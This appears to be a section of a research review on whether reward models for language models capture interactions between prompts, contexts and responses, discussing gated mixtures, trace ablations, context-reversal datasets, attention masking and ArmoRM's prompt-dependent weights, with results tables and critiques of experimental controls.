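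A constant gate is a poor control when the real gate usually selects a single expert. Averaging the gate's weights then creates a blend that the model never used in training, and the blend may do better or worse for that reason alone. Shuffling avoids this by giving each prompt the weights that the gate computed for another prompt, so the weights are as varied as before but no longer match the prompts. In the detail example, half the askers would get the wrong weights and accuracy would fall to 50%. A stricter version shuffles only among prompts on the same topic, which tests whether the gate has learned anything beyond the topic.

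Both interventions test only whether a trained model relies on its gate. The experts learned to work with that gate, so accuracy may fall under either intervention even if a model trained without one would have done just as well. Retraining with a constant gate tests that possibility.

One experiment in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* came close to a constant-gate test, though it wasn't designed as one. On a frozen backbone and the same Reddit data, a single head got 70.7% of test pairs right and a conventional mixture of five experts got 72.9%. But the mixture's gate gave all five experts nearly equal weights on every prompt. Because the experts were linear, the mixture was almost equivalent to a single scalar head, so its gain of about 2 points probably came neither from gating nor from a richer set of possible functions. The training objective may have helped. Chance is also a plausible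 explanation, because a single run of a mixture without added regularisation scored 70.7% in a separate ablation. The mixture whose gate did vary sharply between prompts got 70.2%.

The models in that comparison also differ greatly in size. The single head has one weight for each entry of the backbone's vector. The mixture has five heads and a gate with 128 hidden units, or about 133 weights per entry. A control of equal size would be one ungated head with a hidden layer of about 133 units. If it matched the mixture, extra parameters would be enough to explain the gain. Either model could still have captured an interaction, because a nonlinear head can also combine features of the prompt and response. Only a crossed design would reveal whether it had.

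Removing an expert tests its influence more directly than reading its gate weight does. *Beyond Routing Weights* points out that gate weights show which prompts an expert is used for but not how it scores the responses. An expert with a weight of 0.9 has no effect on a comparison if it gives both responses the same score. The paper therefore selects the examples most closely associated with each expert, removes the expert, and counts how often the mixture's preferred response changes.

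If two experts have learned the same thing, removing either one changes almost no verdicts, even when what they learned matters a great deal. A high count of changed verdicts shows that an expert has influence but not that it captures an interaction, since an expert that pushed every prompt in the same direction would have influence too. An expert whose removal changes verdicts mainly on the prompts the gate sends to it would be evidence of a prompt-response interaction. A randomly chosen expert is a useful control, and *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* included one when it raised experts' weights instead of removing them.

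### Disabling the trace

The equivalent test for a generative reward model is to run the same weights with and without a written trace. If nothing else about the scoring changes, any difference must come from the trace and the computation that goes with it. The scoring method can itself greatly affect accuracy. Zhou and Li scored responses with the same seven-billion-parameter model in four ways, including marking each response separately and ranking all the candidates at once, and pair accuracy ranged from 43.8% to 66.8%. If one judge writes a trace and gives a mark out of ten, while the other gives the probability of a "yes", the comparison could easily measure the effect of the verdict's format instead of the trace.

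A judge trained to reason before every verdict may do badly when a prompt forbids reasoning, simply because it was not trained to answer directly. This is similar to the problem with frozen gates. A fairer baseline is a judge that starts from the same weights and is trained on the same comparisons to answer directly. Taking several votes from it on each pair could make the two judges' computation similar, although repeated votes do not add the serial steps that a reasoning trace does.

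If the trace helps, replacing it with one the judge wrote for another pair tests whether its content matters. The judge then completes the verdict from the swapped trace. If accuracy does not drop, the judge was either ignoring the trace or benefiting from extra tokens of any kind.

A crossed version is more informative about interactions. It keeps the brief and detailed replies and a prompt saying that an expert is asking, but inserts the trace the judge generated when a child was asking. If the verdict now favours the brief reply, the context was affecting the verdict through the trace. If it still favours the detailed reply, the judge was using the context directly from the prompt. The trace should stop before it says which reply is better, because otherwise the judge may just copy the conclusion.

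### How much do interactions add to a list of criteria?

All these tests analyze a finished reward model. Another approach starts with an additive model of people's choices, allows interactions step by step, and checks whether each step improves predictions of unseen choices. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a larger study of how much of people's preferences stated criteria can capture. They collected real decisions about texts, such as which answers won a bounty (a reward that a user of a question-and-answer site offers for a good answer). A language model read each text in full and scored it on dozens of criteria. Spangher and colleagues then fitted several kinds of model to predict the decisions from those scores.

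A linear model gives each criterion a fixed weight. An additive spline model replaces each weight with a curve, so a criterion can, for example, matter only up to a point, but the model still adds up separate effects. Boosted trees are sums of many small decision trees. A tree of depth two checks at most two conditions before it gives a value, so it can make the effect of one criterion depend on one other. Trees of depth four and six can combine up to four and six criteria, respectively. The last two models are more flexible in other ways. One averages the outcomes of the 50 most similar texts, and the other fits a linear model to random wave-shaped functions of the scores.

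The results are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen winning text gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen losing one. Guessing gives .5. Every model used the same five-way splits, which kept related texts in the same part, and every figure is for texts the model did not see in training.

| Model | Mathematics Stack Exchange bounties (23,972 texts, 59 criteria) | Stack Overflow bounties (23,498 texts, 85 criteria) | Creative writing (6,600 texts, 60 criteria) |
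|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | .717 | .772 | .658 |
| Additive splines | .718 | .774 | .654 |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | .720 | .776 | .655 |
| Boosted trees, depth 4 | .720 | .776 | .643 |
| Boosted trees, depth 6 | .720 | .776 | .639 |
| 50 nearest neighbours | .699 | .754 | .636 |
| Random Fourier features | .681 | .684 | .625 |

Going from splines to trees of depth two, which allows pairs of criteria to interact, raises the AUC by only .001 to .002 on each task. Larger combinations add nothing on the two bounty tasks and lower the AUC by .012 or more on creative writing, which has fewer texts to learn from. Even the small gains may not be real. Spangher and colleagues regard a larger gain of .003 to .004, from combining all the fitted models in a related experiment on the bounty tasks, as within the variation between random seeds. When they added explicit products of the 20 strongest criteria,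 the AUC fell to .707 and .761.

This is good evidence that a weighted sum of these criteria loses almost nothing by leaving out interactions *between* them. It is much weaker evidence about human preferences in general, or about reward models that must handle many kinds of prompt.

One reason is that a criterion may already contain an interaction, as a "calibration" objective would. One of the strongest criteria for accepted mathematics answers is a "brief, inevitable, clear argument", and a judge that reads the whole text can withhold credit for brevity when the argument is unclear. This interaction would appear in the fitted models as an additive effect.

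Spangher and colleagues chose criteria by sparse regression, which also favoured additive models because it drops criteria that add little to a weighted sum. In the confidence example, tone has almost no average effect when about 54% of the comparisons involve correct answers. Sparse regression would then discard tone, and a tree fitted to the remaining criteria could not capture how the effect of tone depends on correctness.

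Most importantly for gates, each task holds the context roughly fixed. All the mathematics answers, for example, come from one site, with one kind of reader and one kind of reward. If a dataset never includes both experts and children, no model fitted to it can learn that they want different amounts of detail.

Spangher and colleagues varied the context in other experiments, with conflicting results. When predicting story upvotes, they let the eight strongest criteria have different effects in different genres. The AUC was .681, against .684 for a model given only the genre. But when they predicted which posts moderators would remove from four Reddit communities devoted to books and long-form fiction, the AUC was .606 for one model covering all four and .696 to .837 for separate models of each community. The criteria, the judge and the fitting method were the same throughout.

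They conclude that the communities disagree about which criteria matter, which would be an interaction between context and criteria. That is plausible for moderators, who enforce different rules, but the comparison probably exaggerates the disagreement. The pooled AUC also compares posts from different communities, so it can fall simply because one community removes more posts than another. Computing the pooled model's AUC separately for each community would remove that problem.

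### Why attributions are weaker evidence

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) conclude nearly the opposite, that single features have weak effects and their interactions influence preference learning. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 169,000 pairs of assistant responses labeled with human choices, and added four features to text-based reward models: length, toxicity, whether the response is a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. Most of these features alone barely separate chosen responses from rejected ones. For example, chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and about 72–73% of both count as refusals. Yet adding all four features raised the best model's AUC from .74 to .84.

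A large gain from features that look weak alone would fit an interaction. It would also fit four features that each add a little independent information, and the paper's own ablation leans that way. Added one at a time, length, toxicity, refusal and similarity raise the AUC by .03, .06, .02 and .05. Those gains sum to .16, while all four together add only .10. If the features mattered mainly in combination, the joint gain would more likely exceed the sum. (AUC gains need not add up even in an additive model, so this doesn't rule interactions out.)

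Oprea and Bâra also use attribution methods, which divide a model's score among its inputs. SHAP, one of the two methods, averages how much the score changes when a feature is added, over all the orders in which the features could be added. This averaging can hide an interaction, as the confidence table shows. The baseline is the hedged wrong answer, with a value of 0, and the answer to be explained is the confident correct one, with a value of 3. If correctness comes first, it adds 1 and confidence then adds 2. If confidence comes first, it subtracts 3 and correctness then adds 6. The averages are 3.5 for correctness and −0.5 for confidence. An additive scorer that always adds 3.5 for correctness and subtracts 0.5 for confidence would get the same attributions for this answer, even though it contains no interaction.

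LIME, the other method, explains a response by deleting words from it and fitting a linear model to the changes in the score, so it has no terms for interactions between the words.

Attributions can reveal an interaction if the same input gets different values in different settings. In one of the two pairs Oprea and Bâra analyse, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The word "alcohol" contributes +0.72 to the score of a reply that suggests breathing exercises and +0.14 to one that is glad the user is enjoying their drinking. This suggests the effect of "alcohol" on the model's score depends on the words around it. But this is one pair, and it is evidence about the model, which may have learned an interaction that is absent from people's preferences. Held-out accuracy is stronger evidence because it compares the model's predictions with choices that were not used in training.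 If adding an interaction term improves those predictions and nothing else has changed, the term has captured something about the choices.

Oprea and Bâra could have run that test, because their reward formula has a separate term for products of the text representation and the four features. But their ablation adds and removes only the features, not the product term on its own.

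## Do scalar reward models change their ranking when the context changes?

Scalar reward models change their rankings with the context, though less often than they should, and how often they do so depends heavily on the training data. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an existing reward model on examples whose labels reverse when the context changes. Its accuracy on a crossed test rose from 86.7% to 98.5% with the same backbone and scalar head.

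### A dataset of reversals

Two annotators comparing the same pair of responses agree only about 65% of the time, partly because they can rarely tell from the prompt who is asking or why. Each annotator makes an assumption, and the reward model learns a blend of these assumptions. To address this, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset called Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), because no open dataset at the time had labels that depended strongly on a stated context. Each pair of responses in RPR comes with one context in which the first is better and another in which the second is better.

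One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response covers vitamin C, dietary fibre and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. The second covers sales, consumer choice and supply chains. The first is better if the essay should include nutritional facts and history, and the second is better if it should consider the effect on the food industry.

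RPR expresses each context both as a criterion, which names the desired quality, and as a scenario, which describes a situation that implies the criterion, such as a student writing for a nutrition class or preparing for a business competition.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the criteria, scenarios and responses. The team took the prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed those with an explicitly correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo proposed two specific criteria and a response to suit each. Its instructions were to avoid direct opposites, such as brevity and detail. It then reviewed the proposals, with instructions to reject doubtful ones. About 32,000 of the original 42,000 prompts passed this first review. After a second round for the scenarios, 10,167 remained for training and 1,000 for testing.

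The researchers judged 100 criteria questions and 100 scenario questions without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% and 95% of the labels, respectively. The check was small and the judges knew the project well, but it suggests that few labels are wrong. The strict filtering also makes the test easy, as Pitis and colleagues acknowledge. A high score shows that a model can apply a clear context, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles close calls.

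### The same architecture with different training data

They fine-tuned Mistral RM, a reward model with seven billion parameters and a scalar head, on about 34,000 examples: 10,167 with criteria, 10,167 with scenarios, and 13,333 ordinary comparisons from UltraFeedback. They trained for one epoch and updated only a small set of added weights.

The table also includes Multifaceted Bench, a test the team built from another group's data by pairing responses to the same request under different system prompts (standing instructions that a developer gives a language model). Neither Mistral RM nor the version fine-tuned on RPR was trained on that data.

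| Model | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM, no context | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| Mistral RM | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Mistral RM fine-tuned on RPR and UltraFeedback | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Mistral RM fine-tuned on criteria without reversals | 90.8% | 79.8% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

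Without the context, every model's accuracy is close to 50%, as it must be for any scorer that can't see the context. With the context, even the original Mistral RM is far above chance, so ordinary preference training had already produced some prompt-response interactions. Fine-tuning on RPR removed most of the remaining errors. Accuracy without the context stayed at 51%, so the gain can't come from better scoring of general response quality.

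The fine-tuned model also beat Llama 3 Instruct, which has ten times as many parameters, and GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison is a little unfair to both, since neither had trained on RPR and both gave a score without writing out reasoning first. On Multifaceted Bench, a fairer test, the fine-tuned model still led Llama 3 Instruct by 10 points.

The fourth row of the table is the most useful control. For that version, Pitis and colleagues used 40,000 examples from the Preference Collection, which also attaches a criterion to each comparison. In the matching test set, Mistral RM picks the right response 89.4% of the time without seeing the criterion, so the criterion seldom changes the answer. Training on this larger dataset helped much less on RPR and lowered accuracy on Multifaceted Bench from 67.9% to 64.1%. Training on many criteria is evidently not enough to make a model use them if it can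 predict most of the labels without them.

The Bradley-Terry loss shows why reversals are different. Suppose a context-blind scorer gives two responses a gap of $d$, and each response is better in half of the contexts. Its average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{-d}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{d}),$$

which is smallest at $d = 0$, where it equals $\log 2$, or about 0.69. That is the loss from guessing. The only general way to reduce it is to make the gap depend on the context. The Preference Collection puts much less pressure on a model to do that.

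The same fine-tuning also improved a smaller reward model, based on Gemma with two billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 96.8% on criteria, from 65.5% to 90.9% on scenarios and from 59.7% to 68.1% on Multifaceted Bench. On Multifaceted Bench, this is about the same accuracy as the original Mistral RM, which has more than three times as many parameters.

### Instructions that reverse the whole ranking

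Each context in RPR favours one of two good responses. Pitis and colleagues also tried two blunter criteria on ordinary comparisons from Preference Bench (the Preference Collection's test set) and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Under the "nonsense" criterion, responses should be nonsensical and ratings random, so the scores should agree with the original labels half the time. Under the "negative" criterion, responses should be bad examples and poor responses should get higher ratings, so agreement should fall well below half.

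| Model | Nonsense, Chatbot Arena | Nonsense, Preference Bench | Negative, Chatbot Arena | Negative, Preference Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM | 66.7% | 80.8% | 64.8% | 50.5% |
| Fine-tuned on RPR and UltraFeedback | 53.5% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.8% | 49.3% | 39.3% | 30.9% |

The original Mistral RM mostly kept its usual ranking. On Chatbot Arena, it agreed with people 77.6% of the time with no criterion, and asking for bad responses only reduced this to 64.8%. Fine-tuning helped in all four cases, although RPR contains no instructions like these. If the fine-tuned model had fully applied the negative criterion, it would have reversed its normal ranking and agreed with Chatbot Arena's voters about 23% of the time. It agreed 51.8% of the time, so its general preference for good answers and the instruction to prefer bad ones roughly cancelled out.

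### Inferring the context and judging within it

All these tests supply the context. In practice a reward model often has to work it out from the prompt, and Pitis and colleagues derive a bound that separates the two tasks. Let $\Delta_z$ be the true gap in value between two responses in context $z$, and let $p(z)$ be the probability of that context given the prompt. Let $\hat\Delta_z$ and $\hat p(z)$ be the reward model's versions of the same quantities. If the right overall gap is the average over contexts, the error is

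$$\sum_z p(z)\Delta_z - \sum_z \hat p(z)\hat\Delta_z = \sum_z p(z)\big(\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big) + \sum_z \hat\Delta_z\big(p(z) - \hat p(z)\big).$$

The equality comes from adding and subtracting $\sum_z p(z)\hat\Delta_z$. Taking absolute values gives

$$\text{error} \le \sum_z p(z)\,\big|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big| + \sum_z \big|\hat\Delta_z\big|\,\big|p(z) - \hat p(z)\big|.$$

The first sum measures mistakes in judging responses within a context, and the second measures mistakes in inferring the context. An ordinary reward model never computes $\hat p$ explicitly, so the bound can be used to analyse the model's errors but doesn't describe how it works.

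In the detail example, the detailed reply is worth 2 points more than the brief one to an expert and 2 points less to a child. If the prompt doesn't reveal who is asking and the two are equally likely, the true average gap is 0. A model that scores both replies correctly for each asker but assigns an 80% probability to an expert gives a gap of $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2$. This error is entirely in the second sum and comes from the wrong probability, not a missing interaction. Now suppose the prompt says that a child is asking, and a second model still scores the detailed reply 2 points higher. Its error is 4, entirely in the first sum, because it lacks the interaction between asker and detail.

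More specific contexts make judging easier but are harder to infer. At the extreme, the context could be "the preferred response is the first one", and the only difficulty would be inferring it. The fine-tuned model's accuracy falls as the contexts become less specific, from 98.5% with criteria to 96.2% with scenarios and 80.3% with user profiles. Each profile describes one person's tastes and is used for every prompt.

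The profiles also give a rough measure of how much accuracy is lost when a user's profile has to be inferred. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the RPR test set as five imaginary users would, then tried to reconstruct each user's profile from some of that user's choices. The fine-tuned reward model matched 52.8% of the labels without a profile, 63.7% with a profile reconstructed from 2 choices, 76.2% with one reconstructed from 32 choices, and 80.3% with the true profile. Inferring the profile from 32 choices therefore lowered accuracy by only about 4 points. Most of the remaining errors occurred even with the true profile, but some of the labels may be wrong, because GPT-4 Turbo itself reproduced only 73.8% of them when it scored the responses directly.

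With real votes from Chatbot Arena, inferring the context seems to be the larger problem. When GPT-4 guessed the context from the prompt and the two answers, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 had also seen which answer the voter chose, accuracy reached 90.9%. Those contexts partly leak the answer, so 90.9% is not a fair estimate of what better inference could achieve. But with the same contexts, the original Mistral RM reached only 85.9%, so fine-tuning on reversals improved how the model judged human choices within a context.

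### Newer models on a harder crossed test

RMGAP (Zhou and Li, May 2026) is a benchmark that pairs each of four responses with each of four prompts. It covers 24 combinations of model and scoring method, and its 1,097 sets of responses come from chat, writing, reasoning and safety tasks. The prompts describe a need or a situation without naming a style, so they are more like RPR's scenarios than RPR's criteria.

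| Model | How it scores | Pairs right | Best of four picked | Same ranking for three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar head | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ranks all four responses | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ranks all four responses | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probability of answering "yes" | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
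| Qwen3-235B | Marks each response out of ten | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |

The best scalar model scores well above the 50% and 25% that a context-blind scorer would get, so it has captured some prompt-response interactions. It is still far from capturing all of them, since its pair accuracy is what a model would get by applying the context correctly in 40% of comparisons and guessing in the rest. How much better a model could do is uncertain, because the labels come from language models. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the sets by hand but don't report human accuracy.

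Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a sibling of the best model, got 67.99% of pairs right. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the same model almost never ranked a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. It evidently adjusts far better for the kind of answer a prompt calls for than for whether confidence is justified. Doing well on prompt-response interactions therefore doesn't guarantee doing well on response-response interactions.

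An eight-billion-parameter model with a scalar head did as well as a prompted judge almost thirty times its size, which is evidence against the idea that a scalar head is a severe handicap. Zhou and Li didn't test any reward models trained to reason, so the result isn't evidence against those. Their generative models were general-purpose language models. They either prompted these models for marks or a ranking, or used their token probabilities as scores.

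The last column also needs care, because a scorer that ignored context would be perfectly consistent. Consistency is therefore only desirable if the model is also accurate. At equal accuracy, the scalar model looks much more stable than the large judge. But Zhou and Li shuffled the four responses before each ranking request to offset the judge's position bias, so a judge whose ranking depends on the order of the list would be inconsistent even if the wording never changed. The order can't affect a scalar model, because it scores each response separately. Repeating one wording with several shuffles would show how much of the difference comes from position.

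RM-Mistral-7B's result on RMGAP looks more like a technical fault than a finding. The model, which Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned, got 50.0% of the pairs right and picked the best response 25.2% of the time. One scalar model in the study repeated its ranking across wordings only 0.6% of the time. This is almost certainly RM-Mistral-7B, since no other scalar model had chance-level accuracy. Such inconsistency points to random scores rather than a model that ignores context. The same model got 86.7% on RPR's criteria, so an error in loading or running it is a plausible explanation.

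### How much attention the context receives

If a reward model underuses the context, its internal workings may show why. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B using HH-RLHF and measured its attention weights, which determine how much each earlier position in the text contributes when a transformer updates the vector at a given position. Here, the context is the whole conversation before the response, including the user's last message.

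Across the network's layers, the context received about 5% to 22% of the attention. Dou and colleagues consider this too little, but the response received only 6% to 20%, and in most layers no more than the context. Most of the attention went to the special markers that separate parts of the text, a pattern that other researchers have found in many language models. Low attention from the final position is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use the context, because the vectors for the response already include information from the context, added in earlier layers, and can pass it on.

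Their masking experiment is more direct. The reward model chose the right response in 72.0% of validation pairs with the full context. Dou and colleagues then hid the context from the beginning onwards and measured accuracy again:

| Share of context hidden | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

They conclude that the model learned a shortcut, judging mostly by the response alone. The end of the table suggests a milder reading. Accuracy drops by almost 7 points when most of the last tenth of the conversation is also removed, and that part often contains the question that the response answers. Dou and colleagues also found that the information relevant to judging a response clusters near the end of the context in HH-RLHF. Training on such data does little to teach a model to use the earlier parts, and ignoring them lowers its accuracy only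 slightly on this dataset.

They also edited contexts by hand so that a good response no longer suited them, and found that the response still received a relatively high reward. Scores for different prompts are not comparable, so this result alone doesn't show that the model ignores context. A crossed design would have also scored a second response that suits the edited context and checked whether it scored higher than the first.

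The remedy, AttnRM, keeps the linear head but adds two terms to the training loss. A language model first marks the segments of the context that matter for judging the response. One term rewards attention to those segments, and the other penalises concentrating attention on a few tokens. On four sets of comparisons from outside the training data, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. Dou and colleagues also averaged the rewards of several reward models trained without the attention terms, which gave 60.1%, so most of the gain is possible without those terms. On summarisation, a policy trained with AttnRM's rewards won 62% of comparisons against one trained with the standard model's rewards and lost 29%. Summaries depend heavily on the source text, so better use of context could explain that result, but none of these tests changes the context to reverse which response is preferred.

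### Is the training data at fault?

The RPR experiments are strong evidence that a scalar head can express these interactions and that reward models don't learn them from ordinary preference data. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, July 2026) examined what they learn from such data instead. For each of two human preference datasets, the researchers trained the same one-billion-parameter reward model separately on 25 overlapping subsets. Each comparison was in 20 subsets and absent from the other 5, so they could measure how much training on a comparison raised the model's probability of choosing correctly.

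The reward models memorised features of how the datasets were collected. In PRISM, where the replies come from 21 language models, they learned which of those language models people tend to prefer and memorised the exceptions. In the other dataset, they memorised the preferences of a group of users who had mostly joined in a second wave of recruitment. For unseen comparisons, they relied too heavily on simple cues such as length and compliance with the request. The cases they had to memorise included short preferred answers and refusals.

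Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models trained this way can't yet judge quality when it depends on context. They inferred this from the shortcuts and did not score the same responses under different contexts. They think the data is only part of the cause. The models fitted comparisons with a large difference in human ratings especially well after training on them, when ideally they would memorise only comparisons with close ratings. They suspect that the Bradley-Terry loss encourages this, since a model can keep lowering it by widening reward gaps that already have the right sign. The training loss for PRISM also took the size of the rating difference into account, which may have contributed, but the pattern also appeared in the dataset where the loss did not.

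*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a more serious objection to blaming the data. Scalar reward models were given a user's past choices as context, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and had to predict which of two new responses the user would prefer. In one of the paper's datasets, UF-P-2, a model without the user's history gets 49.9% right, so there is no general preference it can use instead. By the argument from the loss, training on this data should force the model to learn how preferences depend on the user.

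With a backbone of half a billion parameters, adding a user's history of labeled comparisons raised accuracy on the training data from 48.4% to 97.1%, but accuracy on new comparisons was only 53.3%. Wang and colleagues also swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history, so that it described a user with the opposite tastes. Across three datasets and two backbones, only 14% of the initially correct predictions changed. The models were using the history, but probably through cues such as which questions the user had asked. Those cues can identify a user in the training data but don't help with a new user.

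Changing how the history enters the model worked far better. In the method that Wang and colleagues propose, each past choice adjusts a weight matrix inside the backbone before the new responses are scored. If $k_i^+$ and $k_i^-$ are the internal vectors of the chosen and rejected responses in choice $i$, a new response with vector $k$ receives a correction proportional to

$$\sum_i \big(k_i^+ - k_i^-\big)\cdot k,$$

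at least in the simplified single-block model that they analyse. The correction is positive for responses that resemble what the user chose and negative for those that resemble what the user rejected. It is a product of the user's history and the response, in other words an interaction term that the architecture supplies, and swapping all the labels reverses its sign. Accuracy on UF-P-2 rose to 75.4% with the same backbone and training data, and 78% of predictions changed when the labels did. The score still came from a scalar head.

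The difference from RPR probably comes from what the model has to infer. RPR states or strongly implies the desired quality in language that a pretrained backbone already represents well. With a list of past choices, the model has to discover what quality the chosen responses share, and the smallest models may be too weak to do that. Wang and colleagues tested nothing larger than one billion parameters, so a bigger backbone might learn it from the same data. Small models still reached only 51.8% on UF-P-2 with a method that summarises the history in words.

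The training data looks like the main problem when the context is stated in words. When a model must infer the context from examples, the right labels may not be enough, and how the context reaches the score also matters. The evidence doesn't point to the scalar head itself in either case. Any gate adapted on RPR has a high baseline to beat, because a plain scalar model with the same backbone and the same reversals already gets 98.5% of the criteria and 96.2% of the scenarios right.

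## Does weighting named objectives by prompt capture context?

The best evidence that prompt-dependent weights help comes from ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 named objectives. On RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses, Wang and colleagues report a score of 89.0 with the gate and 84.9 with learned weights that stay the same for every prompt. Context probably explains most of that gap. But RewardBench doesn't test the same responses under different prompts, so the result provides little evidence of how closely the weights follow what each prompt requires.

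### How ArmoRM scores a response

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM on a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters that had already been trained as an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. They froze this backbone and trained only the layers above it.

Wang and colleagues first fitted a linear layer by least squares to predict ratings, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The training data were about 585,000 responses from eight datasets, rated on 19 objectives: five general qualities from a dataset called HelpSteer, five from UltraFeedback, five for code, one for safety and three for overall quality. No response had ratings on all 19 objectives, so the fit ignored missing ratings.

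Some objectives nearly duplicate each other, such as HelpSteer's "correctness" and UltraFeedback's "truthfulness". Wang and colleagues kept both because 200 people in the United States rated correctness, while GPT-4 rated truthfulness. The gate can therefore shift weight between graders as well as between qualities.

The gate reads the backbone's vector at the last token of the prompt, which has 4,096 entries. Llama 3 processes text from left to right, so this vector can't depend on the response. Three hidden layers of 1,024 units and a softmax turn it into the 19 weights. Counting one bias per unit, the gate has

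$$\underbrace{4096\cdot 1024+1024}_{4{,}195{,}328}+\underbrace{2\,(1024\cdot 1024+1024)}_{2{,}099{,}200}+\underbrace{1024\cdot 19+19}_{19{,}475}=6{,}314{,}003$$

parameters. That is about 1,500 times as many as a scalar head on the same vector, though tiny next to the backbone.

The last stage trains only the gate, on about a million comparisons from ten preference datasets. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with the gap between the two final scores multiplied by a learned factor $\beta$ because the scores are averages of numbers between 0 and 1 and the gaps are small. $\beta$ starts at 100, so a gap of 0.03 becomes 3, which predicts a 95% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. This stage took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor.

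### How the verbosity correction works with the gate

Before the gate applies its weights, ArmoRM subtracts a multiple $\lambda_k$ of the verbosity score $r_v$ from each objective. Expanding the final score gives

$$R=\sum_k g_k(x)\,\big(r_k-\lambda_k r_v\big)=\sum_k g_k(x)\,r_k-\Big(\sum_k g_k(x)\,\lambda_k\Big)r_v.$$

The first sum includes verbosity's own term, $g_v r_v$, so the net coefficient on verbosity is $g_v-\sum_k g_k\lambda_k$, which can be negative even though every gate weight is positive. If the rule that each corrected objective should be uncorrelated with verbosity is applied to verbosity itself, then $\lambda_v=1$, which cancels $g_v$ and leaves only the penalties from the other objectives.

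Suppose the objectives besides verbosity are helpfulness, with $\lambda=0.5$, and safety, with $\lambda=0$. Response profile A scores 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and 0.8 for verbosity. Profile B scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3. After the correction, helpfulness is 0.5 for A and 0.35 for B.

| Prompt | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Net coefficient on verbosity | Score of A | Score of B |
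|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invites unsafe answers | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.10 | 0.340 | 0.790 |
| Asks for help with mathematics | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.45 | 0.480 | 0.405 |

The ranking reverses because the weights changed, and this reversal is a prompt-response interaction. The verbosity penalty also changes with the prompt, from 0.10 to 0.45. But as long as the multiples aren't negative, the penalty can shrink to zero but can't become a bonus.

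Real weights are harder to interpret than the ones in this example. Wang and colleagues' documentation for the released model, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, lists the three largest coefficients for a request for synonyms of "beautiful": 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction following. The algebra predicts the negative coefficient, but the large weight on code complexity is odd because the request has nothing to do with code.

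The weight on code complexity needn't be a mistake. That score came from ratings of code, but on ordinary prose it may track something useful, such as how elaborate the answer is. The gate is trained only to produce correct rankings, so its weights don't have to match the objectives' names. One example can't show how common this is, but it is a reason not to treat sensible-looking or strange weights as proof of whether the model captures context.

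### What the gate adds to fixed weights

ArmoRM's backbone came from a Bradley-Terry model that scored 83.6 on RewardBench, 5.4 points below ArmoRM. To build ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues added ratings on 19 objectives, the verbosity correction, a million preference comparisons and the gate. The June 2024 preprint reports no scores for versions with only some of these additions, so any of the changes could have produced the gain.

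The version published that November includes the missing control. Wang and colleagues learned one set of weights for all prompts, using the same objectives, verbosity correction and training setup.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior sets (half weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry backbone | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| 19 objectives, fixed weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 |
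| 19 objectives, gate | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |

The ratings, the correction and the extra comparisons together account for 1.3 points, and the gate accounts for the other 4.1. Nearly four-fifths of the gate's gain comes from the Chat Hard category.

Extra capacity is a less convincing explanation here than for most architectures. The backbone and the objective scores are frozen, and the gate gets only the prompt as input, not the response, so training it can't improve the detection of errors or good writing. Its 6.3 million parameters only set how much each existing score counts for a given prompt.

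The gate could still improve the score without using context, because its average weights may suit RewardBench better than the learned fixed weights do. The fixed weights are fitted to the training comparisons, and the benchmark has a different mix of prompts. The category scores are consistent with this explanation. With the gate, the score fell by 2.5 points on Chat and rose by 14.5 on Chat Hard, and a stronger penalty on verbosity for every prompt could plausibly produce this pattern. Holding the gate at its average weights, or shuffling its weights between prompts, would settle the question, but Wang and colleagues report neither test.

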